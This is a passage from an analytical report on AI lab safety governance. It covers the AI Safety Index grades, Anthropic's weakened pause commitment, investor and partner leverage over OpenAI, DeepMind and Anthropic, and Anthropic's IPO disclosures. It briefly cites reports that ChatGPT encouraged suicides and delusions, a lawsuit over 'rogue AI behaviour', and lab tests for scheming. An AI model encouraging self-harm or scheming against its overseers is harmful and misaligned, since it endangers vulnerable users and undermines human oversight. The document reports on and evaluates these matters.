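The panel probably marks more strictly than a random group of AI researchers would. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Outsiders can't tell how far the seven experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The White House study is easier to check because its researchers published all 480 scores with their reasons.

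### Which companies moved, and why

Between July 2025 and July 2026, six of the seven companies graded in both editions gained between 0.02 and 0.26 points, while xAI lost 0.58. The letter grades exaggerate some changes. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C after December 2025, but its new score is only 0.02 below the boundary. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, so some of the movement may come from the grading rather than the companies. The best grade has risen only slightly since the first edition in 2024. Anthropic came top that year with a C, and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

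The Future of Life Institute also lists each company's progress and recommends next steps. Sorting the progress into disclosure and practice shows roughly what the companies get credit for.

| Company | Credit for disclosure or policy | Credit for practice | A change the institute wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed safety framework that promises outside audits | Solid tests for scheming and for AI that does research on its own | Restore the pause commitment |
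| OpenAI | Regular reports on misuse of its models | Broad risk assessment and strong external testing | Stop leaders from overriding the company's safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Framework that now covers manipulation and use inside the company | Strong watermarking | Make clear who can halt a release |
| Meta | More detailed safety framework | Rewards for finding weaknesses that could lead to catastrophe | Protect whistleblowers better |
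| xAI | None | None | Build a substantial safety team |

Disclosure seems to account for much of Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. The institute credits the company with a more detailed framework and a reasonable written policy on whistleblowers, but also reports that it suppresses dissent and enforces an agreement that bars criticism. The evidence on xAI is harder to interpret because the company didn't answer the survey. The institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team there, but some of xAI's safety work may be invisible to outsiders.

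There is little evidence that the index caused any of the improvements. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that participation shows companies care. He gave no example of a changed decision, and he has an interest in the index's success. Participation has also stopped growing. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition (Fortune, 2025), and five of nine did for the next. New laws are a more likely reason for the fuller frameworks, because several labs published theirs as American and European deadlines approached.

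Some encouraging evidence comes from the group Ranking Digital Rights, which since 2015 has scored technology and telecoms companies on how they treat users' rights. Kogen (2024), cited in the White House study, read the group's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the group's 2018 index gave social movements clear, newsworthy information that they could use. A scorecard may therefore work mainly by helping people who already want to pressure a company.

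The next editions of the AI Safety Index could provide a better test. Researchers could list every change the institute recommended in July 2026, have experts pick equally difficult changes it did not recommend, and see which ones the labs make. If labs make the recommended changes much more often than the others, the index probably has some influence.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The index's most serious finding, according to the Future of Life Institute, is that all four have since weakened or abandoned those pledges, and some have made pausing depend on what competitors do. Anthropic has published its old and new policies and its reasons for the change, so outsiders can examine its decision closely.

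Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help novices make biological weapons. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risk acceptable.

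Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in some circumstances.

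| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
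| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI or energy. None of these promises would require Anthropic to delay if it were in a close race with even one careless rival, which is also when commercial pressure to release a model would probably be strongest.

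But the old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency, but from the second version of the policy, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In their view, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others didn't match them, and in 2026 it switched to starting from looser ones that it will tighten if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not reduce any safeguards already in place.

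Anthropic's main reason is that if careful labs pause while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. The company concedes that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also says that tests for dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous, so reaching a threshold did not give the clear evidence that might persuade governments to act. It adds that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one lab alone might be unable to meet the strictest security standards, which are meant to stop the most capable state hackers.

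Williams and Freund also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because it might then have had to pause. A promise with severe consequences can make a lab's own risk assessments less reliable, especially if nobody outside the lab checks them.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but became more positive because they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still criticise Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was binding, and worry that other labs will use the change as an excuse.

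Honesty is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to change the policy, but it doesn't justify the earlier impression that the pledge gave. For more than two years, people could reasonably have trusted the company more because of a promise it was unlikely to keep. The pledge was a weak signal of commitment because it required little sacrifice until a pause became necessary. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any lab could say.

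The old policy may still have changed what Anthropic did. The company says it developed better classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers) to meet the policy's requirements, and began using them with other new safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own success, but the example is specific and plausible. If the account is right, the promise reached the third rung of the ladder of change (staff and money). The policy also seems to have spread, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. The promise seems to have worked for measures the company could afford, but Anthropic withdrew the most expensive part before it had to act on it.

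Anthropic has replaced its pause commitment with a published roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch ambitious security research projects. Outside experts must review the risk reports only in certain cases. Later changes let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These arrangements make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, but none requires the company to pause.

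### Did investors want the change?

None of these accounts ties Anthropic's decision to investors. The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor and others reported. The headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links the change to threats from the US Department of Defense. The timing alone is weak evidence of that link, and people inside Anthropic had been pushing for the change for about a year.

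Investors could still have influenced the decision without asking for anything. A long pause would have reduced the revenue they were paying for, and Anthropic's leaders had a large personal stake in the company's value. But a lab that sincerely believed it could do more good at the frontier would have made the same decision, so we can't infer the motive from the decision.

### Do investors use the scores?

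It is unclear whether investors consider these scorecards. The Future of Life Institute says its index is meant to help policymakers and the public tell real safety measures from empty promises, and to put pressure on companies through their reputations, but doesn't mention investors. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the grades as a concern for companies that buy AI, but cautions that the grades don't certify how safely a particular model performs.

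The index's overall grade would be a poor basis for an investment contract. If a backer agreed to release $1 billion only if a lab scored at least 2.7, the boundary for a B-, Anthropic's score of 2.66 would lose it the money by 0.04 points, a gap that one panel member could easily account for. The lab would also have good reason to lobby the panel. The backer would do better to make the investment conditional on one of the institute's recommendations, such as removing leaders' power to override OpenAI's safety advisers.

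Investors may prefer the ratings they already buy over public scorecards. One example is the ESG risk label Anthropic received before its listing. However, ESG agencies often disagree with one another, and such a label measures risk to the investor rather than to the public.

### Paperwork and pressure

Critics argue that scorecards reward labs for publishing documents. The White House study partly supports this view, since a company could lose points simply by saying nothing. So does the Future of Life Institute's advice to companies on raising their scores with "relatively modest effort". For four of the nine companies, that advice includes publishing a full safety framework.

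Anthropic's score is the clearest problem for the index. Between July 2025 and July 2026 the company dropped its most demanding promise, yet its overall score rose slightly and its safety framework still got the highest grade of the nine, a B-. The panel severely criticised the change, and may have given Anthropic credit for better testing or for its new reports. But an investor who looked only at the overall grade could not have told that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

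Transparency doesn't explain the whole ranking, however. Converting the letter grades in the six areas to numbers and averaging them without the grade for information sharing gives Anthropic 2.40, OpenAI 1.98, Google DeepMind 1.80 and Meta 1.00, so the top four stay in the same order. This is only a partial test, because the panel also relied on published documents to grade the other areas.

Defenders of scorecards reply that outsiders can't put pressure on a lab if they don't know what it has promised or done. In the argument over pausing, critics could compare Anthropic's policies line by line because the company had published every version. A lab that had never published a framework could have made the same decision without anyone noticing. If scorecards gave no credit for disclosure, labs would have even less reason to expose themselves to this kind of criticism.

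Disclosure is necessary, as the defenders say, so scorecards should measure it, but they should score it separately from safety work. They could give one mark for what a lab reveals and another for what outsiders can confirm it does, and list separately any promises the lab has weakened since the last edition. An independent auditor could inspect security practices that a lab has to keep secret and publish only whether the lab passed.

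## Cases in which backers and partners had power over an AI lab

A large investor or supplier can ask a lab for private information before committing money or computing power, and can withhold either if it dislikes the answer. Since 2014, journalists, court witnesses and the companies themselves have described several episodes in which a backer or partner had this kind of power. Most of these witnesses had a stake in the outcome, so their accounts warrant more caution than emissions records do.

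### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, then a start-up, for around $500 million in 2014. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reports that one condition of the deal was that Google create an ethics board for the project. Facebook apparently wanted DeepMind too, so the founders could have sold to someone else if Google had refused.

The founders lost most of that leverage when the sale closed, because they could still threaten to resign but couldn't take the company back. The condition was also vague. *Popular Science* asked what exactly an ethics board would mean and answered "No idea".

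DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks. The managers had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

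Singh gives a financial reason for the refusal: Google had paid over $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Alphabet may therefore have had no particular view about safety. The managers' motives are uncertain too, since people who run a subsidiary often want more freedom from the parent company. There is also no evidence that an independent DeepMind would have trained or tested its models differently.

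The episode is better evidence about enforcement. After the sale, the people with the most reason to complain if Google broke the condition were its own employees. The sale contract could have let outsiders enforce the condition, for example by giving independent trustees the power to block certain uses of the technology. A board of Google executives can catch mistakes, but it is unlikely to overrule Google on a decision worth a lot of money.

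### A joint safety board that its members bypassed

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which gave Microsoft a formal part in deciding when to release a model. Under the procedure Microsoft describes, the companies agree on capability thresholds, and the board reviews any model that reaches one before its first release. The review includes assessing what the model can do. Microsoft says the companies set this up well before any law or outside commitment required it and have used it for several models, including GPT-4.

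In 2022, however, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had evaluated it. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described this in court in 2026. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a similar account that *The New Yorker* published that April, in which OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

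OpenAI's leadership also misreported the joint board's decisions, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told its directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the Indian test.

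Microsoft's description and these accounts can both be true, because the joint board could have reviewed GPT-4 thoroughly before its public launch in 2023 and still have missed an earlier test. The accounts may rely on some of the same insiders, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

The joint board apparently had no means of stopping Microsoft, which had a commercial reason not to wait because it wanted the model for its own product. A partner in that position is a poor choice to enforce a release rule. The rule still had an effect, because skipping the review gave the directors more to object to. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the test in India one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

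### Microsoft's veto

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, wanted the company's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause, which would require OpenAI to stop competing with another developer that came closer than OpenAI to building AGI safely and to give that developer its resources.

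This was Amodei's main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger, according to Tech Brew, which drew on his notes as reported by *The New Yorker*.

Microsoft had reason to want a veto, because it would lose much of what it had paid for if OpenAI handed its resources to a rival. The veto made one of OpenAI's most expensive safety promises depend on the consent of a company that would suffer if OpenAI kept it. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he isn't a neutral witness. But his account fits a general pattern in which investors use contracts to protect themselves against outcomes that would wipe out their stake.

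Microsoft agreed to new partnership terms with OpenAI in October 2025. At the same time, the attorneys general of Delaware and California reached agreements with OpenAI about its charter. Delaware's agreement requires OpenAI's for-profit company to use the charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California's requires it to publish them. Neither agreement mentions a Microsoft veto, so keeping the charter in force does not by itself free OpenAI to help a rival.

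### Who brought Altman back?

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat. According to California Insider, the directors complained of a "consistent pattern of lying", a lack of candour and problems with safety protocols.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up the paperwork for a new company to employ OpenAI staff who left. He testified in May 2026 that he feared they would leave in large numbers and that other recruiters would hire them. He also said he couldn't get a clear answer from the directors about the dismissal, and called the affair "amateur city". Altman returned within days.

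GZERO Media's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee* attributes Sam Altman's return as CEO to pressure from both the staff and Microsoft. OpenAI emphasises the staff's role in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, which attributes his return to a wave of support that included "virtually all of OpenAI's employees". OpenAI also rejects its critics' claim that those employees were protecting the value of their shares.

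The staff might have succeeded without Microsoft, since a lab that loses nearly all its researchers is worth little. But Microsoft probably mattered most because it made their threat to resign more credible, having already prepared a place where they could continue their work with enough computing power. If so, researchers who looked only at Microsoft's votes and board seats would have missed nearly all of its influence.

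The directors' complaint was largely about honesty, and they explained it badly, so it is too simple to describe this as a fight between safety and profit that profit won, as critics often do. More employees might have supported the directors if they had immediately published their evidence about the joint safety board. Still, the outcome shows that a nonprofit board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if staff and the main supplier of computing power can make the dismissal too hard to sustain.

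Microsoft then took a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024. OpenAI added five independent directors within months and set up a whistleblower hotline. Tech Brew gives a less favourable account, in which Altman's allies filled the board and an independent investigation of the allegations against him never produced a written report.

### SoftBank's $20 billion condition

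In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' earnings. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the arm. By 2025 investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap, and one of them made part of its investment conditional on the change.

SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an investment of up to $40 billion, including up to $10 billion from co-investors. OpenAI would get $10 billion in April 2025 and up to $30 billion more in December. The second payment would be only $10 billion unless, by the end of the year or in some circumstances by early 2026, OpenAI changed how it divided profits among its backers. Up to $20 billion, half of the maximum investment, therefore depended on this change.

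In its letter to California, OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its structure, and that the investments it secured depended on changing that structure soon. OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate, because it wanted the state's permission for the change. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested does not really limit a company's ability to raise funds. An investor who put in $1 billion under such a cap could still take out $100 billion.

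Zingales is right that the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. Obsolete replies that investors who fought to remove it must have thought this possible. SoftBank's contract also supports OpenAI's side of the argument, since an investor doesn't usually make $20 billion depend on something it considers unimportant. Investors may have disliked the complexity as much as the cap.

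SoftBank's terms have almost everything the theory of conditional finance requires: a specific change, a deadline, and a large sum that the investor can withhold if the lab doesn't comply. But the condition concerned how profits are divided. SoftBank could have required an outside safety audit in the same way, and its announcement contains no such term. In February 2026 SoftBank committed another $30 billion to OpenAI, subject only to "customary closing conditions" (SoftBank Group, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026).

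### What two attorneys general obtained

OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its plan in court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state.

SoftBank's deadline probably gave both officials more leverage, because a long court case could have cost OpenAI up to $20 billion. It also put pressure on them, since they would share the blame if a major employer ran short of money. *Obsolete* reports that OpenAI's executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving California if they didn't get their way. However, Altman later said he had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave.

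OpenAI initially proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business, but in May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Delaware's, Kathy Jennings. OpenAI's letter about the decision also cites discussions with both offices, along with advice from civic leaders. Campaigners, former employees and Elon Musk also opposed the plan, so the officials don't deserve all the credit. Even so, this is unusually good evidence of influence, because OpenAI dropped a plan after objections from officials who could have sued it.

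The two officials then spent months negotiating the details. The terms below come from Delaware's announcement and the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors, and it can remove them | The two boards had nearly the same members |
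| Safety decisions | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits | Directors can believe that staying ahead of rivals serves the mission |
| Releases | The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even of a model within OpenAI's own risk limits | The committee has to be willing to do it |
| Oversight | Senior staff are available to meet California's attorney general every quarter | Nothing requires the meetings to be public |
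| Later changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission | Notice is not a veto |
| Disputes | A San Francisco court settles disputes over the memorandum | The attorney general has to take OpenAI to court |

The nonprofit's board, not the officials, gave the safety committee the power to halt a release, which sounds like the most valuable of these. It did so on 15 September 2024, three weeks before Delaware began its review. California's memorandum describes the committee's right to approve safety-related actions as "consistent with current practice". The officials preserved this power through a restructuring that might have ended it, and made it harder to remove quietly.

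Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal is arguably such evidence, though its quick reversal supports Weissman's wider point that the control is illusory.

Obsolete adds that the two boards had the same members when the deal closed, except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. A director on both boards would have to overrule decisions he or she had helped make. OpenAI agreed to have at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year. Obsolete also argues that four of the for-profit company's eight directors may not be independent, since one is Altman and three run businesses that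 could benefit from OpenAI's success. OpenAI did not respond when asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

Some former employees who had opposed the restructuring were more positive. Page Hedley called the safety committee's powers and the rule about considering only the mission "silver linings". Todor Markov thought the result was better than he had expected, because the nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which gives the attorneys general an ongoing way to enforce it.

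Investors evidently found the terms acceptable. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own commitment on 26 December 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The plan removed the profit caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion. Microsoft could also have blocked the plan, but agreed to it in return for the new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

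The investors may have been willing to pay in full because they considered OpenAI so valuable that an occasional delay didn't matter, or because they expected the safety committee to halt very little. If they expected few halts, they gave up little by accepting the committee's power, so that power is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. Outsiders will learn much more the first time the committee holds back a major model than they did from the agreement.

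The attorneys general may also have affected OpenAI's products directly. In September 2025 they wrote to its board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions, and warned that they would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely. The day before they approved the restructuring, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. The timing suggests that the attorneys general may have influenced these changes, but the press, customers and the victims' families would have put pressure on OpenAI over deaths linked to its product anyway.

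Bonta told Fortune (2025) that the concessions he had secured meant safety "will be prioritized". A year later California took OpenAI to court. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) reports that the state wants an order for OpenAI to obey the law, test and develop its models safely, and pay for its violations. These are allegations, but the lawsuit suggests that California did not think quarterly meetings and a safety committee were enough. Unlike the banks that pledged to reach net zero, the state was willing to act against the company it was overseeing. The lawsuit does not necessarily mean that OpenAI broke the agreement, because the state had reserved its other legal rights when it signed the memorandum.

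### Suppliers that own part of Anthropic

Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power as well as money, which may put them in a better position than SoftBank to ask for safety measures. As strategic partners, however, they have few votes, so any influence over how Anthropic trains and tests its models would have to come through supply contracts, conditions on future payments, or private conversations.

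Anthropic has promised to buy several hundred billion dollars' worth of computing capacity, much of it from companies that own shares in Anthropic or have lent it money, according to Caldecott's *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. At that pace, a commitment of $300 billion would equal about nine years of revenue, although Anthropic expects to grow.

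A supplier that invests in an AI lab gains as both a seller and a shareholder when the lab uses more computing power. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the money on that company's computing services, the cloud company gets the $10 billion back as revenue, minus the cost of providing the services, and still owns the shares. It therefore has a financial reason to encourage more training and more use of the lab's models.

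Long commitments to buy computing power also make caution more expensive, as Caldecott suggests when he writes that they give Anthropic an incentive to fill the capacity it has ordered. For example, suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost a lab $2 billion in sales but leave it with $1.5 billion of computing power it didn't need. The delay would cost $0.5 billion if the lab could cancel that computing power, but $2 billion if it had to pay regardless. A supplier could reduce this problem by letting the lab postpone payments whenever it delays a release for safety reasons. This would cost the supplier some money, but it would make it easier for the lab to be careful without giving the supplier any control over it.

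Having two large suppliers also makes it harder for either one to pressure a lab. If Amazon threatened to limit Anthropic's computing power unless Anthropic tested a model for longer, Anthropic could try to buy more from Google, and it could try to buy more from Amazon if Google made the threat. This helps the lab resist demands to be less careful as well as demands to be more careful.

There is no well-documented case of either company using its position to strengthen or weaken a safety practice at Anthropic. They may have asked for changes privately, or they may be content with how Anthropic already works. A backer that picked a lab partly for its reputation for safety would have less reason to intervene, and its concern for safety would then have affected its choice of lab rather than the lab's practices. The ties could also affect people outside the industry. Caldecott warns that losses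 at the lab could spread through its investors and lenders to the wider financial system.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

In 2026 the US Department of Defense clashed with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused to let anyone use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, and as part of the federal government it could threaten a company with much more than a lost sale.

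Anthropic's refusal was still in place in November, when Caldecott listed it among the company's practices that may help keep AI use within safe bounds. A promise kept through a dispute with a powerful government is better evidence of commitment than one nobody has challenged. The refusal probably belongs on the fourth rung of the ladder of change, as a decision that brought a loss or at least risked one.

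Either principle or commercial interest could explain Anthropic's refusal. The company earns most of its revenue from businesses, so losing a government customer would hurt it less than it would hurt a defence contractor. Many of its employees and customers may have admired the refusal, in which case giving way could have done the company more harm than holding out. Investors had reason to want a quick settlement, whatever they thought of the two limits, because a long dispute with the government threatens any company's value. If any of them pressed for a compromise on the limits themselves, they did not get it.

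The refusal also concerns how customers use a finished model, and a lab can keep such a rule without changing how it trains or tests models. In the same year, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. A pause could have made it fall behind the other leading labs, whereas losing military work was unlikely to. The two decisions fit the theory that a lab keeps the promises that don't threaten its competitive position.

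### Early backers who cared about safety

Investors who worry about AI risk have sometimes tried to gain influence by investing early. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on AI risk, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic when they were young companies. An early investor can get to know the founders, help choose the first directors and argue for safety before the company's practices are established.

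The investor's share then shrinks as the company raises money. Someone who owns 10 per cent of a lab and buys no more shares will own

10% × (1 − 0.15)⁵ ≈ 4.4%

after five funding rounds in which the lab each time sells new shares equal to 15 per cent of the enlarged company. After ten rounds the stake is about 2 per cent. The lab's decisions meanwhile become more dangerous, so the investor has the most influence when there is least to decide. A special right, such as a veto over weakening the safety policy, wouldn't shrink in this way, but later investors might insist on its removal.

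Musk's experience with OpenAI is an extreme case. He co-founded it and funded it when it was purely a nonprofit. He later sued, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports. He clearly believes that his early support did not keep OpenAI to its purpose. A federal jury sided with Altman in 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

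Musk is an unreliable judge of this, since he owns a competing lab and testified that he had supported creating a for-profit arm. OpenAI calls his campaign against it harassment for commercial gain. His case still illustrates that a donor who wants lasting influence has to write conditions into the gift, because afterwards there is no payment left to withhold.

### Which way the pressure went

The episodes differ most in what the stronger party wanted and whether it could enforce it.

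| Episode | Demand or promise | Direction | Means of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind sale, 2014 | An ethics board | Towards safety | None visible after the sale | By 2021, a board mostly of Google executives |
| Joint board, from 2021 | Review before release | Towards safety | None visible | Microsoft skipped it in India |
| Microsoft's veto, 2019 | No merger with a rival without Microsoft's consent | Against a safety promise | A contractual veto | Never used |
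| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Bring him back | Disputed | Jobs and computing power for departing staff | He returned within days |
| SoftBank, 2025 | Change how OpenAI divides profits | Towards profit | Up to $20 billion withheld | OpenAI complied |
| Attorneys general, 2025 | Keep nonprofit control and the safety committee | Towards safety | Legal action | OpenAI complied |
| Defense Department, 2026 | Drop limits on military use | Against a safety promise | Government power | Anthropic refused |

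In these cases, investors wrote enforceable terms to protect their money, while the investors and partners who promised safety relied on goodwill. The safety terms that a court could enforce came from public officials. Oehmke and Opp's model would predict this of investors who aren't willing to accept a lower return. The cases provide little evidence about whether an investor's safety condition would work, because none of these investors is known to have imposed one with a penalty attached. SoftBank's success suggests that labs respond when the sum is large enough, though OpenAI's managers already wanted the same change.

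These cases are too few to show how often backers improve safety. If five lab-investor relationships picked at random showed no improvement, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because that rate would produce five failures in a row about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). These cases are also far from a random sample, because journalists are much more likely to report boardroom coups and lawsuits than a cloud provider's successful request for two more weeks of security tests.

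Five of the seven episodes involve OpenAI, which Musk's lawsuit forced to reveal far more than labs normally do. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a lab with fewer leaks and no trial had had similar disputes. For years, for example, the public knew the joint safety board mainly through Microsoft's favourable description, and learned of the skipped review from a book, a magazine investigation and court proceedings.

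## How stock market investors treated safety at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic had to disclose far more about itself before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its finances, who controls it and what might go wrong, and investors who dislike what they read can decline to buy. The listing is therefore a useful natural test of whether investors who cared about AI safety would ask for more of it, since they could do so just before investing tens of billions of dollars.

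### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company also gave no assurance that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify every capability it needed to restrict. The risk section is 69,800 words long, about 30 per cent of the filing.

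Warnings like these are partly a legal defence, since shareholders who lose money after a clear warning will struggle to claim that the company hid the danger. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic treated each harm only as a possible cost to itself. For example, it mentioned overreliance on AI once and never mentioned the loss of professional skills. Chakravorti wants a second document about harms to everyone else. He has a stake in the idea, since he created a register of AI harms that could supply much of the document's content, but his criticism is fair because a filing written for investors is of little use to people who want to know about harm to outsiders.

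In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that even the risks to humanity got too little attention. He writes that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI, which is what many of its critics most want it to stop doing.

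On 2 November Anthropic made the filing more specific on that subject, adding that it might "imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This was important news for buyers, but there is no sign that an investor had asked for it.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Experts cited in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

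### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic has five classes of shares and sold only one to the public. The table combines information from the filing and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist |
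| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers almost everything that shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic warned that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even an investor that bought every Class A share would lose to the founders, whether it wanted faster releases or longer testing.

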